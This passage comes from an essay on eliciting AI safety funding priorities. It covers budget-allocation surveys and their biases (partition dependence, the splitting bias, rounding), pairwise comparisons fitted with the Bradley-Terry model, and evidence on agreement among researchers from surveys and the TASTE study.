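The same term is subtracted for every option, so the differences between amounts still equal the differences in V. But the amounts no longer measure how good the agendas are overall. At the solution, the last dollar does the same amount of good in every agenda that receives money. A respondent who reasons like this and answers 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 thinks the next dollar is worth as much in alignment theory as in interpretability, even though she gave interpretability four times as much money.

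This theory also changes the meaning of the zero. When the formula gives a negative amount, the respondent has to write zero, so the funder can't tell whether robustness missed a grant narrowly or by a wide margin. The difference theory on its own would put robustness exactly 10 points below alignment theory, which is more precise than her answer justifies.

In another version, the respondent gets a bonus for spreading the money around. Collewet and Koster measure the spread with entropy, which is highest when all shares are equal. This version leads back to ratios. It also implies that nobody gives an option exactly zero, because the bonus for the first dollar always justifies spending it. The respondent left a line empty, which is evidence against using this version for her.

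The theories predict different results when the list or the budget changes, so the foundation can test them. Suppose it adds a sixth agenda and the respondent gives it 20 percent. The other funded agendas would all lose the same number of percentage points under the difference theory, and the same fraction of their shares under the ratio theory.

| Agenda | First answer | New answer if differences stay the same | New answer if ratios stay the same |
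|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 40% | 35% | 32% |
| Scalable oversight | 30% | 25% | 24% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 20% | 15% | 16% |
| Alignment theory | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| Robustness | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sixth agenda | – | 20% | 20% |

Alignment theory's budget falls by half in one column and by a fifth in the other. Neither column would be right if the sixth agenda closely resembled interpretability, because a sensible respondent would then fund it mostly from interpretability's share.

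Doubling the budget to 40 million dollars separates the theories more clearly. If the ratios stay the same, the amounts become 16, 12, 8, 4 and 0 million. If the differences stay the same and robustness had narrowly missed being funded, each agenda gets an extra 4 million, and the amounts become 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4 million.

Differences in cost make budget allocations harder to interpret. In some of the health experiments that Collewet and Koster review, treating one group of patients cost more than treating the other, and respondents could see how many people their money would treat. A preference for treating more patients could mean that respondents cared about cost-effectiveness or wanted to treat as many people as possible regardless of cost. Giving a large share to an AI safety agenda is similarly ambiguous, because the respondent may think the work is valuable or only that it needs expensive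 computing power.

### The pull towards equal shares

All these theories assume that the amounts reflect the respondent's preferences, but they may also depend on the number of lines on the form. Benartzi and Thaler (2001) found in *Naive Diversification Strategies in Defined Contribution Saving Plans* that some people saving for retirement divided their contributions evenly across the funds their plan offered. The share they put into stocks therefore depended on how many of those funds were stock funds.

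Experience with budgets does not seem to eliminate this tendency. In *Corporate Capital Allocation*, Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011) found from company records that firms' capital budgets leaned towards equal shares for each business unit. Lobbying by the heads of weak divisions could explain this, so the researchers also asked experienced managers to divide capital among the divisions of an imaginary firm, where nobody could lobby them. Their allocations still varied with how the firm was divided up.

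Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, explain the pattern as anchoring. People start with equal shares, then adjust them towards what they want, and stop too early. A simple formula for this idea is

stated share = p × equal share + (1 − p) × preferred share

where p is the strength of the pull, from 0 to 1. Take a colleague of the respondent who would really like to give 60, 25, 10, 5 and 0 percent to the five agendas. If p is one half, he writes down 40, 22.5, 15, 12.5 and 10. Interpretability loses 4 million dollars of the 20 million, and robustness gains 2 million that he never wanted it to have.

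An even split can reflect what a researcher believes, for example that five agendas are about equally good or that each has only a few excellent projects to fund. An even average is still weaker evidence that the list influenced people. If five respondents each give everything to a different agenda, every agenda averages 20 percent, although nobody split the money. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, make this point about studies of how people weight the criteria in a decision, where averages tend towards even weights and don't describe what individuals did. To find out whether the list causes even splits, researchers have to keep the options the same and divide them into lines differently.

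### One line or several

Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, asked graduate students what percentage of a university's financial aid should go to applicants from each of six income brackets. For one group, five of the brackets were below 75,000 dollars a year and the sixth covered all higher incomes. For the other group, one bracket covered all incomes below 75,000 dollars and five covered the rest. The first group gave 95.9 percent of the aid to families below 75,000 dollars, and the second gave them 47.7 percent. The students knew that the brackets were arbitrary and that they could enter 0 or 100 percent for any bracket.

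Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, repeated the experiment and found a similar result with 121 people at Wesleyan University, where financial aid had been the subject of protests and many participants received it themselves. They expected strong opinions to weaken the effect, but the figures were still 94.7 and 49.4 percent. In a second experiment, 98 people saw both sets of brackets side by side and used the last digit of their student number to find out which one to fill in. This made it obvious that the grouping was arbitrary, but the figures were almost the same, at 93.0 and 51.7 percent. Telling respondents that the grouping is arbitrary is evidently not enough to prevent the effect.

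*Diversification bias and partition dependence* (Li, 2022) was the largest of these replications, with 607 Americans recruited online and a plan registered in advance. In the financial aid task, the averages of the two groups were 2.1 standard deviations apart, which is smaller than the 3.5 found in 2005 but still very large. Fox and colleagues had found that people who knew more about wine were less affected by how a wine list was grouped, but Li found no sign that expertise helped. Although this result concerns wine rather than AI safety, it gives funders a reason not to assume that specialists are immune.

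Grouping may not affect every kind of choice. In *Partition dependence in consumer choice*, Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018) tested another of the 2005 designs, in which people picked sweets from bowls that grouped the varieties in different ways. They found no clear effect in three experiments with 300 participants. But choosing a few sweets is very different from dividing a budget, so this result gives a foundation little reason to think that grouping won't affect its budget exercise.

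The same thing happens when people assign weights to criteria, and researchers call it the splitting bias. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives broken down into three, four, five or six attributes. Objectives described in more detail got significantly more weight under every method tested. The bias was somewhat smaller with methods that relied on judgments of whole options, which suggests that respondents might do better comparing complete draft budgets than filling in one line at a time.

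If dangerous-capability evaluations are one line of five, a respondent who splits the foundation's 20 million dollars evenly gives them 20 percent, or 4 million. If the organisers list biological, cyber and deception evaluations separately, the list has seven lines and the three evaluation lines together get 43 percent, or 8.6 million. Each of the other agendas drops from 4 million to 2.9 million. A respondent who wants evaluations to have 20 percent, but has a pull of one half toward the even split, would give them 31 percent on the longer list.

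*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* offers another possible cause besides equal splitting, which is that people's answers mostly reflect the rank order of the options and only partly the strength of their preferences. The foundation's respondent could be an example. She would get her 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 by giving her favourite agenda four points, the next three, and so on, then converting the points into percentages. If the organisers split interpretability into two lines and she ranked both at the top, the same method would give the six lines 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Interpretability would then have 9 of the 15 points, raising its share from 40 to 60 percent.

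People may also take the grouping as information. Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein, in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, asked people to pick one item from a menu of six, such as three animal charities and three environmental ones. When the animal charities each had their own line and the environmental ones shared a line, 85 percent chose an animal charity. With the grouping reversed, 53 percent did. The difference averaged 36 percentage points across four kinds of menu. Even splitting can't explain this, because each person chose only one item, but the study found evidence that people took the menu as a sign of what others usually choose. Researchers who see three lines for evaluations and one for alignment theory may likewise conclude that the foundation, or the field, cares more about evaluations.

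Some respondents may also want to be fair to the people working on each research agenda. In *Grouping Promotes Equality*, a set of studies on hypothetical organ transplants, participants divided organs less efficiently among groups of patients than among individual patients. Dividing a budget among agendas also means dividing it among groups of people, many of whom the respondents know.

### Rounding, fixed percentages and forced correlations

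People like round numbers, but a budget doesn't always divide evenly into round shares. Retirement savers are more likely to spread their money evenly over the funds they have picked when the number of funds makes the division easy. An even split gives five agendas 20 percent each, but it gives seven agendas 14.3 percent each, so a respondent may write 15 for six of them and 10 for the last. The last agenda then gets a million dollars less than the others because of its place on the list. Rounding also distorts the amounts for small agendas. A respondent who thinks alignment theory should have 3 percent will probably write 5 or 0, which is either 400,000 dollars too much or 600,000 too little.

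Respondents who think in percentages may also ignore the size of the budget. Ten percent for alignment theory is $2 million of a $20 million budget but only $200,000 of a $2 million budget, which might be too little to start a research group. Someone could have good reasons to keep the percentages the same, but a single budget question can't show whether they thought about the size or answered out of habit. Xing and colleagues told all their participants that the university would spend $42.6 million, so their results don't show whether a different sum would have changed the answers.

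The last distortion is purely mathematical. Because the shares must add up to 100, a respondent who gives more to one agenda must give less to the rest. If n lines vary equally and are all equally correlated, the correlation between any two is

−1 ÷ (n − 1)

Shares of a fixed budget must add up to the same total, so they tend to be negatively correlated even if respondents have no opinion about how the agendas are related. If all the shares vary equally, the average correlation between two agendas is −0.25 when there are five agendas and −1 when there are two. In a survey of five agendas, a correlation of −0.25 between the shares for interpretability and alignment theory is therefore not evidence that the field has split into two camps. Changes over time have the same problem, because when one agenda's average share rises, the combined share of the others must fall, even if nobody thinks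 less of them.

### The Meta Coordination Forum surveys

The Meta Coordination Forum is a gathering of people who run or fund organisations that support effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Before the 2023 forum, its organisers asked invitees roughly what percentage of the community's resources should go to each of six goals over the next five years. Of the 45 invitees, 41 responded and 38 answered this question.

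| Goal | Average share | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing existential risk from advanced AI | 47% | 18 |
| Helping humans in the near term | 14% | 11 |
| Helping animals in the near term | 12% | 9 |
| Reducing existential risk from pandemics and biotechnology | 12% | 6 |
| Improving the long-term future in other ways | 9% | 7 |
| Reducing other existential risks | 7% | 5 |

The organisers rescaled the answers so that they added up to 100. In a second question, respondents divided resources between direct work, community building and research on which causes to prioritise, giving them 68, 23 and 8 percent on average. Respondents complained that they couldn't tell which category some work belonged to. For instance, advocacy on AI policy could be direct work or community building. Some said they would divide money differently from people's time, and several said they needed to know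 the current allocation. The organisers advised against putting much weight on the figures.

At the 2024 forum, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 25 attendees and asked them two allocation questions. The first was what rough percentage of resources the community should "devote to the following broad areas over the next five years". Work on the long-term future averaged 45.2 percent, near-term work on animals 23.8 percent and near-term work on humans 22.6 percent. The second was about financial resources and had a longer list of specific causes. AI safety came first with 26.8 percent, followed by global health with 15.7 percent and farm animal welfare with 14.7 percent.

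Individual answers varied widely around the averages, from about 5 to 45 percent for AI safety and from about 25 to 80 percent for long-term work as a whole. Attendees had half an hour for the entire survey, and some said their answers might change if they had longer to think.

The share these leaders gave AI fell from 47 percent in 2023 to 26.8 percent in 2024, but we can't tell from the two surveys whether anyone changed their mind, because the surveys differed in several ways that could each have lowered the figure. AI was one of six options in 2023, so an even split would have given it 17 percent. In 2024 an even split would probably have given it no more than 10 percent, judging by how the remaining money was spread over the smaller causes. The 2024 question was also about money alone, and the organisers had chosen that year's attendees with branding and funding decisions in mind.

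Rethink Priorities also compared the 2024 answers with a 2019 survey of leaders. AI safety had a similar share in both, while global health rose from 10.9 to 16.2 percent and farm animal welfare from 9.5 to 15.2. Those gains, about 11 points in total, had to come from the other causes. The drop in research on cause prioritisation, from 9.4 to 5.5 percent, may therefore be due more to the popularity of global health and farm animal welfare than to disappointment with that research.

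In 2024, respondents answered a separate question about how much of its money the community should spend each year. Their answers averaged 12 percent and ranged from 5 to 25 percent. People who agreed on how to divide a budget could still have disagreed fivefold about how much to spend now. Including a reserve line in the budget would reveal this kind of disagreement.

Both forums treated AI safety as a single budget item. Nobody appears to have published an exercise in which researchers divide a budget among technical alignment agendas such as interpretability and scalable oversight, so the foundation would have no earlier results to compare with its own.

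### Measuring the distortion and reducing it

The most useful precaution is to give different respondents different lists. Half of the foundation's panel, chosen at random, could see a five-line list with one line for evaluations, and the other half could see a seven-line list with three lines for evaluations. If both halves give evaluations about the same total, the grouping probably has little effect on the answers. If the totals differ, the foundation knows roughly how large the distortion is and can warn its board.

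A small panel can reliably detect only large effects. A panel of 25 people divided into two groups would almost certainly detect a difference as large as the one Li found for financial aid. Li also replicated a smaller effect, of 0.43 standard deviations, which the same panel would detect less than one time in five. The foundation could improve the chance of detecting smaller effects by asking each person to fill in both lists, some days apart and in random order.

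Jacobi and Hobbs used such paired answers to estimate the pull towards equal shares and remove it. They asked employees of an electric utility to weight environmental and economic criteria twice, once in a single list and once in stages, then fitted a statistical model to the two sets of weights. The formula given earlier can be used to make a rough version of this correction. Suppose evaluations receive an average of 16 percent of the budget when they are one line of five, and 24 percent when they are split into three lines of seven. The equal share rises by 22.9 points, from 20 to 42.9 percent, but the stated share rises by only 8 points, so p is 8 ÷ 22.9, or 0.35. Removing the pull leaves a preferred share of about 14 percent.

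That figure is reliable only if the formula is. The same calculation, applied to the first experiment by Xing and colleagues, implies that participants really wanted to give 119 percent of the aid to poorer families, which is impossible. The pull evidently isn't the same for every person and every list. A deeper objection to correcting the longer list downwards is that its detail may improve people's answers. Weber and colleagues suggested that detail makes people think of things they would otherwise overlook, so a respondent who sees "cyber evaluations" on its own line may remember a good reason to fund them.

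Another common suggestion is to divide the money in stages. Respondents first divide it among broad areas, then divide each area's share among the agendas inside it. Splitting an area into more agendas no longer raises its total, but the choice of broad areas matters more. Fox and colleagues asked people to divide donations among one international charity fund and four local ones. The international fund got 21 percent when all five were in a single list, and 55 percent when people first divided the money between international and local. Both shares are close to what an even split would give. If the foundation's first stage were "theory" against "empirical work", a respondent who splits evenly would give alignment theory 10 million dollars instead of 4 million. Stages make sense when the broad areas are real divisions of the budget, for example because different programme officers manage them.

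The second stage needs careful wording. In the review of Li's plans for Peer Community In's *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022), Leonardo Cohen warned that people who divide 100 percent twice may not realise that the second 100 percent is only part of the first. The foundation can avoid this by using dollar amounts instead of percentages: "You gave evaluations 4 million dollars. Divide that 4 million among these three kinds."

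Training may help some respondents avoid the splitting bias. When researchers instructed and trained people before an exercise on regulating a lake and river system, most university students avoided the bias, but nearly all of the local residents still showed it. Starting with a balanced list is safer, with lines of similar breadth and none included only because one adviser knew the subject in detail.

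To find out whether respondents are considering the size of the budget, the foundation can ask them to divide both 20 million dollars and 40 million. Identical percentages could reflect a habit or a belief, so the foundation should ask why they chose them. Different percentages show which agendas respondents think can use more money and which they think have nearly all they can use. Rethink Priorities asked organisations at the 2024 forum how large a one-year grant they could take before further spending became less than half as cost-effective as their current spending, and the median answer was 5 million dollars. Asking respondents the same question about an agenda before they divide the budget would give them a sense of how much money it can use effectively.

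Finally, the form can show what other funders already spend on each agenda and update the totals as the respondent enters her own amounts. Someone who sees that her $8 million for interpretability would add to a much larger sum may decide that alignment theory needs it more. The figures have to be reasonably accurate. They can also anchor answers, since a respondent with no firm opinion can copy the current proportions. The foundation can check for this too, by hiding the figures from a random half of the panel.

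## Asking people to compare two options at a time

When respondents choose between two agendas, such as interpretability and robustness, they consider only those two, so their answers depend less on how the organisers divide up the full list of options. On a budget form, splitting one line into three tends to reduce the money given to the other lines. Respondents comparing pairs also don't have to decide what a rating of 4 means or make their figures add up to a fixed total. However, the funder must ask many more questions and usually needs a statistical model to turn the answers into scores.

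### Running the exercise

The organisers write one question to use for every pair, such as "Which agenda would do more good with an extra million dollars over two years, on top of what other funders spend?" The form should have separate "about equal" and "don't know" buttons. Analysts can count "about equal" as half a win for each side, but "don't know" is missing data.

Each respondent can compare all ten pairs if there are five agendas. For a longer list, a computer draws a random sample of pairs for each person from the agendas they say they know. It should also randomize the order of the pairs and which agenda appears first in each.

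Before the survey goes out, the organisers should check that the comparisons link all the options. They can draw a dot for each option and a line between any two that somebody will compare. If theorists compare only branches of theory and engineers compare only kinds of engineering, the drawing will have two separate parts, and nobody can tell from the answers whether the best branch of theory is better than the worst kind of engineering. A few respondents who know both fields can link the two parts by comparing options from one with options from the other.

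The last step is to turn the answers into scores. The organisers can count wins if everyone answers every pair, but when people answer different pairs, counting wins underrates any option that happened to be compared with strong ones.

### From choices to strengths

The Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952, allows for the quality of the opposition. It gives each option i a positive number s_i, its strength, and assumes that

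P(i beats j) = s_i ÷ (s_i + s_j)

Suppose the foundation's panel sees the five agendas as having strengths of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Interpretability, with a strength of 5, should then beat robustness, with a strength of 1, in 5 ÷ (5 + 1), or 83 percent, of the choices between them. The table gives the probability that the agenda in each row beats the agenda in each column.

| Agenda (strength) | Interpretability | Oversight | Evaluations | Theory | Robustness | Share of all comparisons won |
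|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (5) | – | 56% | 63% | 71% | 83% | 68% |
| Scalable oversight (4) | 44% | – | 57% | 67% | 80% | 62% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations (3) | 38% | 43% | – | 60% | 75% | 54% |
| Alignment theory (2) | 29% | 33% | 40% | – | 67% | 42% |
| Robustness (1) | 17% | 20% | 25% | 33% | – | 24% |

Multiplying all the strengths by ten would leave every probability the same, so only their ratios matter.

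In practice, the organisers know the choices and have to work back to the strengths. A computer can start by giving every option a strength of 1 and then repeat this calculation until the numbers settle:

new s_i = wins of i ÷ (sum over opponents j of n_ij ÷ (s_i + s_j))

Here n_ij is the number of times respondents compared i with j. If 20 people answer all ten pairs and the wins match the table, the first round gives 1.36 for interpretability and 0.48 for robustness, a ratio of almost three to one. Later rounds increase the ratio to five to one.

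The model can also rank two options that nobody compared, by multiplying odds along a chain. If interpretability beats oversight at odds of 5 to 4, and oversight beats robustness at 4 to 1, then interpretability should beat robustness at 5 to 1. The assumption that odds multiply in this way can fail when the panel has factions. Suppose 60 percent of respondents always put alignment theory last and 40 percent always put it first. Theory then wins 40 percent of its comparisons and gets a middling strength, although no respondent ranks it in the middle. Fitting the model separately to theorists and to everyone else would reveal the split.

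A strength measures how predictably an option wins, which may have little to do with how much better it is. If all 25 members of a panel think interpretability is very slightly better than robustness, robustness never wins, and the computer keeps raising the ratio between their strengths without limit. The foundation's respondent from the first example causes the same problem, because her ten choices all fit a single ranking. The model has a solution only if, however the organisers divide the options into two groups, at least one option in each group has beaten an option in the other. A common remedy is to add a small imaginary draw between every pair. This keeps the strengths finite, but the size of the largest ones then depends on the size of the draw.

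Reliably ranking two priorities of similar strength takes many respondents. If the strengths in the table are correct and every choice is independent, the foundation would need about 150 people to answer all ten pairs before it could expect a 95 percent interval to separate interpretability from oversight. A panel of 25 would rank the two in the wrong order about one time in five.

### Asking fewer questions

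A list of n options makes n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows much faster than the list. One person spending fifteen seconds on each pair would need almost 23 hours to compare all 5,460 possible pairs in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. If its 53 respondents had split the pairs evenly, each would have made about 103 comparisons, and each pair would have been judged only once.

The model doesn't need every pair. If each sub-area appeared in ten randomly chosen pairs, there would be 525 comparisons, or about ten per respondent. Each sub-area would then have ten wins and losses, and five wins in ten has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points either way. This could separate the top of the list from the bottom, but not tenth place from eleventh. Pairwise comparison also requires respondents who know both sub-areas in a pair, and they are harder to find than people who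 know one.

Adaptive pair selection gets more information from the same number of questions. After each batch of answers, a computer refits the model and picks the pairs whose results are hardest to predict. The information in a comparison is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the favourite wins, so an evenly matched pair provides more than five times as much information as one with odds of 20 to 1. A funder with money for ten sub-areas can save more questions by concentrating on sub-areas ranked near tenth place, since the order of the top three won't change any grant.

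With adaptive selection, a good agenda that loses its first two comparisons by chance may be paired with weak ones for the rest of the exercise, so the organisers should begin with a round of random pairs and keep mixing some in. Adaptive selection also gives respondents only hard choices, which is tiring, and they will seem to disagree more than they do because the computer has left out the easy ones.

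Best-worst scaling gets more out of each screen. The respondent sees perhaps four options and picks the best and the worst. If she sees interpretability, oversight, evaluations and theory, and picks interpretability as best and theory as worst, her two answers settle five of the six pairs. Only the choice between oversight and evaluations stays open. The simplest score is

(times picked as best − times picked as worst) ÷ times shown

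which runs from −1 to +1. Showing each of the 105 sub-areas ten times would take about 263 screens, or five per respondent. But five results from two answers are not worth as much as five separate judgments. If the respondent misread the description of interpretability, three of the results are wrong at once. She also needs to know all four options, which is a lot to ask of specialists. The format suits a list of 15 or 20 agendas that most of the panel has heard of better than it suits a catalogue of narrow sub-areas.

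### Cycles, order and the missing zero

A respondent may prefer interpretability to oversight, oversight to evaluations, and evaluations to interpretability. A cycle like this can be a slip, or it can mean that she thought about importance in one pair and tractability in another. For someone who answers all ten pairs without ties, the organisers can count the cycles from the number of wins, w, that each agenda received:

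cycles = 10 − (sum over the five agendas of w × (w − 1) ÷ 2)

A respondent's answers contain no cycles if the five agendas win 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, and five cycles, the maximum, if each agenda wins two. Random answers contain 2.5 cycles on average. A respondent with four or five cycles either answered carelessly or thinks the agendas are nearly equal, and the organisers can ask her which.

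A panel's majority preferences can form a cycle even when every member is consistent. Suppose one person ranks interpretability first, oversight second and evaluations third. Another ranks them oversight, evaluations, interpretability, and a third ranks them evaluations, interpretability, oversight. Interpretability then beats oversight, oversight beats evaluations, and evaluations beat interpretability, each by two votes to one. The Bradley-Terry model would give all three options the same strength, just as it would if the panel were indifferent between them. Organisers should therefore publish the head-to-head results as well as the strengths.

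The order of the two options can also affect the choice. Suppose respondents pick the first-listed agenda 55 percent of the time when two agendas are equally good. This has the same effect as multiplying the first agenda's strength by 55 ÷ 45, or 1.22. In the table, the real advantage of interpretability, the panel's favourite, over oversight is only a factor of 1.25, so listing oversight first would almost cancel it. Randomising the order makes the effect cancel out on average, and with enough data the organisers can estimate the multiplier as part of the model.

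Comparisons also have no zero point, so one of the five agendas has to come first even if the respondent thinks all five are a waste of money. The foundation can fix this by adding "keep the million dollars in reserve" as a sixth option, which raises the number of pairs from 10 to 15. Any agenda that usually loses to the reserve shouldn't get a grant, wherever it ranks among the others.

### How many times better?

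The organisers can learn how strong a preference is by asking for a ratio: "How many times as valuable is a million dollars for interpretability as a million for oversight?" Suppose the foundation's respondent answers 2, and says that oversight is 3 times as valuable as evaluations. Interpretability should then be 6 times as valuable as evaluations, but when the organisers ask her directly, she says 4. The mismatch gives the foundation an idea of how precise her figures are.

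To reconcile the three answers, the organisers can score each agenda by the geometric mean of its ratios to all three, counting its ratio to itself as 1. For interpretability this is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is 2. Oversight scores 1.14 and evaluations 0.44, so the final ratios are about 4.6 to 2.6 to 1. The geometric mean is also the right way to combine different respondents' answers. If one person thinks interpretability is ten times as valuable as robustness and another thinks it is a tenth as valuable, the ordinary average makes interpretability 5.05 times as valuable as robustness, but if the question is asked the other way round, the average makes robustness 5.05 times as valuable as interpretability. The geometric mean is 1 either way.

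Comparing everything with a single reference option is quicker, because five agendas need only four questions. But the answers then can't contradict one another, so the organisers lose their check on precision.

The blogger Scott Alexander took this approach in *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*. He asked readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in grantmaking, to value a list of goods. He received 61 responses and kept 50, disqualifying the rest mostly for failing a comprehension question. Because a dollar means different things to people who manage different sums, he measured value in extra technical alignment researchers graduating from a programme like MATS. One of the goods was $1 million for a sensible grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. Going by the median answers, it was worth eight researchers, or $125,000 per researcher, though individual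 answers varied widely.

Readers compared the medians and worked out what they implied. The exchange rates they quoted correspond to these values:

| Good | Value in technical researchers |
|---|---|
| Improving US AI policy by 5 percentage points | 65 |
| Improving one big AI company's approach to safety by 5 percentage points | 20 |
| An extraordinary policy specialist | 15 |
| One million dollars for a good grantmaker | 8 |
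| A technical AI academic | 5 |
| A good video explainer | 2 |
| A typical AI journalist | 1.2 |
| A typical policy specialist | 0.7 |

One reader found it extremely implausible that a better AI policy for the United States could be worth only $8.1 million, 13 academics or 32.5 video explainers. Alexander mostly agreed, but his best counterargument was that the leading AI think tanks seemed influential and were asking for grants of $2 million to $5 million, so $8 million might buy that much improvement.

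Part of the trouble was that the survey defined the policy option as moving the centre of the range of possible US policies from the 50th-percentile outcome to the 55th, with outcomes ranked by the respondent's own judgement. Someone who thinks the policies in the middle of the range are about equally useful should value this shift little, and one reader said he would probably take the video explainers instead. Another respondent might see a large difference between the same two percentiles, so the two would be valuing different improvements even though their answers are in the same unit.

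The rates also come from dividing one median by another, so they may be rates that no respondent would accept. Suppose three people value an academic at 1, 10 and 100 researchers, and a think tank at 100, 1 and 10 respectively. Both medians are 10, so the calculated rate is one academic to one think tank, but two of the three people think an academic is worth ten think tanks. Alexander published the raw answers, so anyone can calculate each person's own exchange rate and take the median of those. The organisers of a new survey could ask about the most surprising trades directly.

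One commenter pointed out that $100,000, the figure Alexander rounded to, is four or five times the cost of adding a person to a MATS cohort, which seems to favour expanding MATS. Others objected that the survey asked about a typical graduate, whereas extra money pays for the next person on the waiting list, and that somebody else had often paid for that person's earlier training. Alexander warned against treating the results as more than a very rough starting point. Another commenter analysed the answers and found that they were not random, since people who valued one kind of policy work highly tended to value other kinds too, with similar patterns for outreach and technical research.

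### Two methods, one estimator

Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) tested whether people give the same ratios twice. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), he asked six people who knew the field to estimate the relative value of nine grants made about four years earlier. They answered in ranges. For example, "grant A is 1 to 10 times as valuable as grant B" meant that they were 90 percent confident the ratio was between 1 and 10.

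Participants used an app that asked them to compare pairs of grants and derived a value for each one. They also filled in a tree, comparing each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, and the reference grants with a year's work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Sempere was very surprised that the two methods often gave ranges that did not overlap for the same person and grant. This would have been rare if both ranges had deserved 90 percent confidence, so most of the ranges must have been too narrow. Sempere thought so too, since many spanned only a factor of ten. He suggested that some people may have estimated the expected value instead of the range of possible values, because he hadn't made clear which he wanted.

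After seeing both sets of figures, the participants gave a best guess. Many gave most of the total value to one grant. One person put 71 percent of the value on research at Oxford University into the global politics of AI, 3.3 times as much as on the next grant. About a month after the first estimates, the participants discussed the grants for an hour and divided roughly 100 units of value among the grants. Some found this less painful than comparing pairs.

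Sempere describes the final estimates as mostly in agreement because different people's ranges now overlapped, but overlap is a weak test of agreement. For the Oxford grant, one person's range was 0.1 to 1,000, which would overlap with almost any answer. Another person answered 48 to 90 and a third −16 to 54. These two ranges overlap only between 48 and 54, and the third person thought the grant might have done harm. The change of format could also have brought the answers closer together, and so could social pressure, as Sempere acknowledges. He treats the convergence as only weak evidence of accuracy.

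Negative values also caused a technical problem. A grant that did harm can't be "three times as valuable" as one that did good, and the geometric mean doesn't work when some estimates are positive and others negative. Budget forms can't record harm either, since nobody can allocate less than zero dollars.

The exercise took 20 to 40 person-hours, or about 3 to 5 per grant. For important decisions, Sempere recommends spelling out how a grant is supposed to reduce risk and estimating each step. His quick attempt for the Oxford grant shows that this isn't precise either. He first estimated a 0.081 percent reduction in existential risk, then got 0.52 percent when he replaced the single numbers with ranges. Some of that gap comes from an error, since the probabilities he lists multiply to 0.16 percent, not 0.081. But readers can find and correct the error because he wrote out the steps, which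 they couldn't do if he had only said that one grant is worth three of another.

### How often researchers agree

The best evidence on whether safety researchers agree on which of two proposals is better comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests whether AI models can judge research proposals. For this test, the researchers first had to find out which proposals experts prefer. They used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals, with four assigned to each question.

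The researchers gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (one worthy of a full-time alignment researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues derived preferences from the scores, so a researcher who gave one proposal a 4 and another a 3 counted as preferring the first. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other discussion pair, leaving out ties. Agreement by chance would be 50 percent.

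| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasise that agreement rose from 53 to 68 percent, but this combines the effect of discussion with that of counting only strongly confident judgments. Across all judgments, agreement fell from 53 to 49 percent after discussion, so discussion did not help overall. Among confident judgments, agreement rose by nine points, but each figure comes from only about 60 to 75 comparisons, so the difference could easily be chance. One researcher supplied about half of the confident comparisons after discussion, and their agreement on these was 62 percent, compared with 59 percent across all their solo judgments.

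Some evidence suggests that talking did more than cancel out random errors. Averaging a confident researcher's original score with their partner's gave only 57 percent agreement. A foundation could reasonably include a discussion, but it should also record people's confidence and their answers from before the discussion. Otherwise it won't know whether the discussion is what improved the results.

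For their test, Baig and colleagues then kept confident, post-discussion judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points, including pairs of proposals written for different questions. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with 77 percent of the preferences.

That figure depends on how they calculated it. For many pairs of proposals, no other researcher in the opposing discussion pair had scored both, so the two scores came from different people, who might differ in how generously they score. Counting only the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals gives 83 percent. Leaving out the four most common proposals gives about 70 percent, on 52 pairs. A single researcher also set the preferred answer for 38 of the 92 pairs, so the test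 partly measures agreement with that person's taste.

More importantly for a funder, the 77 percent applies to pairs that the researchers had chosen for being easy to agree on. Only 18 of the 92 pairs compare proposals for the same question, although the researchers had scored 135 such pairs. This selection makes sense for testing models, which requires clear right answers, but the 77 percent would be a misleading estimate of how often two experts agree about a typical pair of proposals. The unfiltered 53 percent is a better guide. Mistakes about close pairs usually matter less, since the proposals are similar in value, but those are also the pairs a funder most wants advice on.

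Researchers might agree more about whole agendas than about these proposals. All the proposals came from one model, went through several rounds of filtering and were about 280 words long, so the differences between them may have been small. Researchers had also thought about each one for only about ten minutes, including the discussion, whereas many have thought about interpretability for years. But long experience might only make them surer of opposing views.

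The recorded discussions help to explain the disagreements. An AI model sorted 129 of them by main cause:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what would work or how future AI would behave | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know the relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
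| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Almost a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or missing background. Better descriptions and more time could reduce these. Telling respondents which quantity to judge should help with the weights. Discussion may not resolve disagreements about what will work, and a funder may not want it to, because these are the disagreements that matter for a portfolio.

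### AI models as judges

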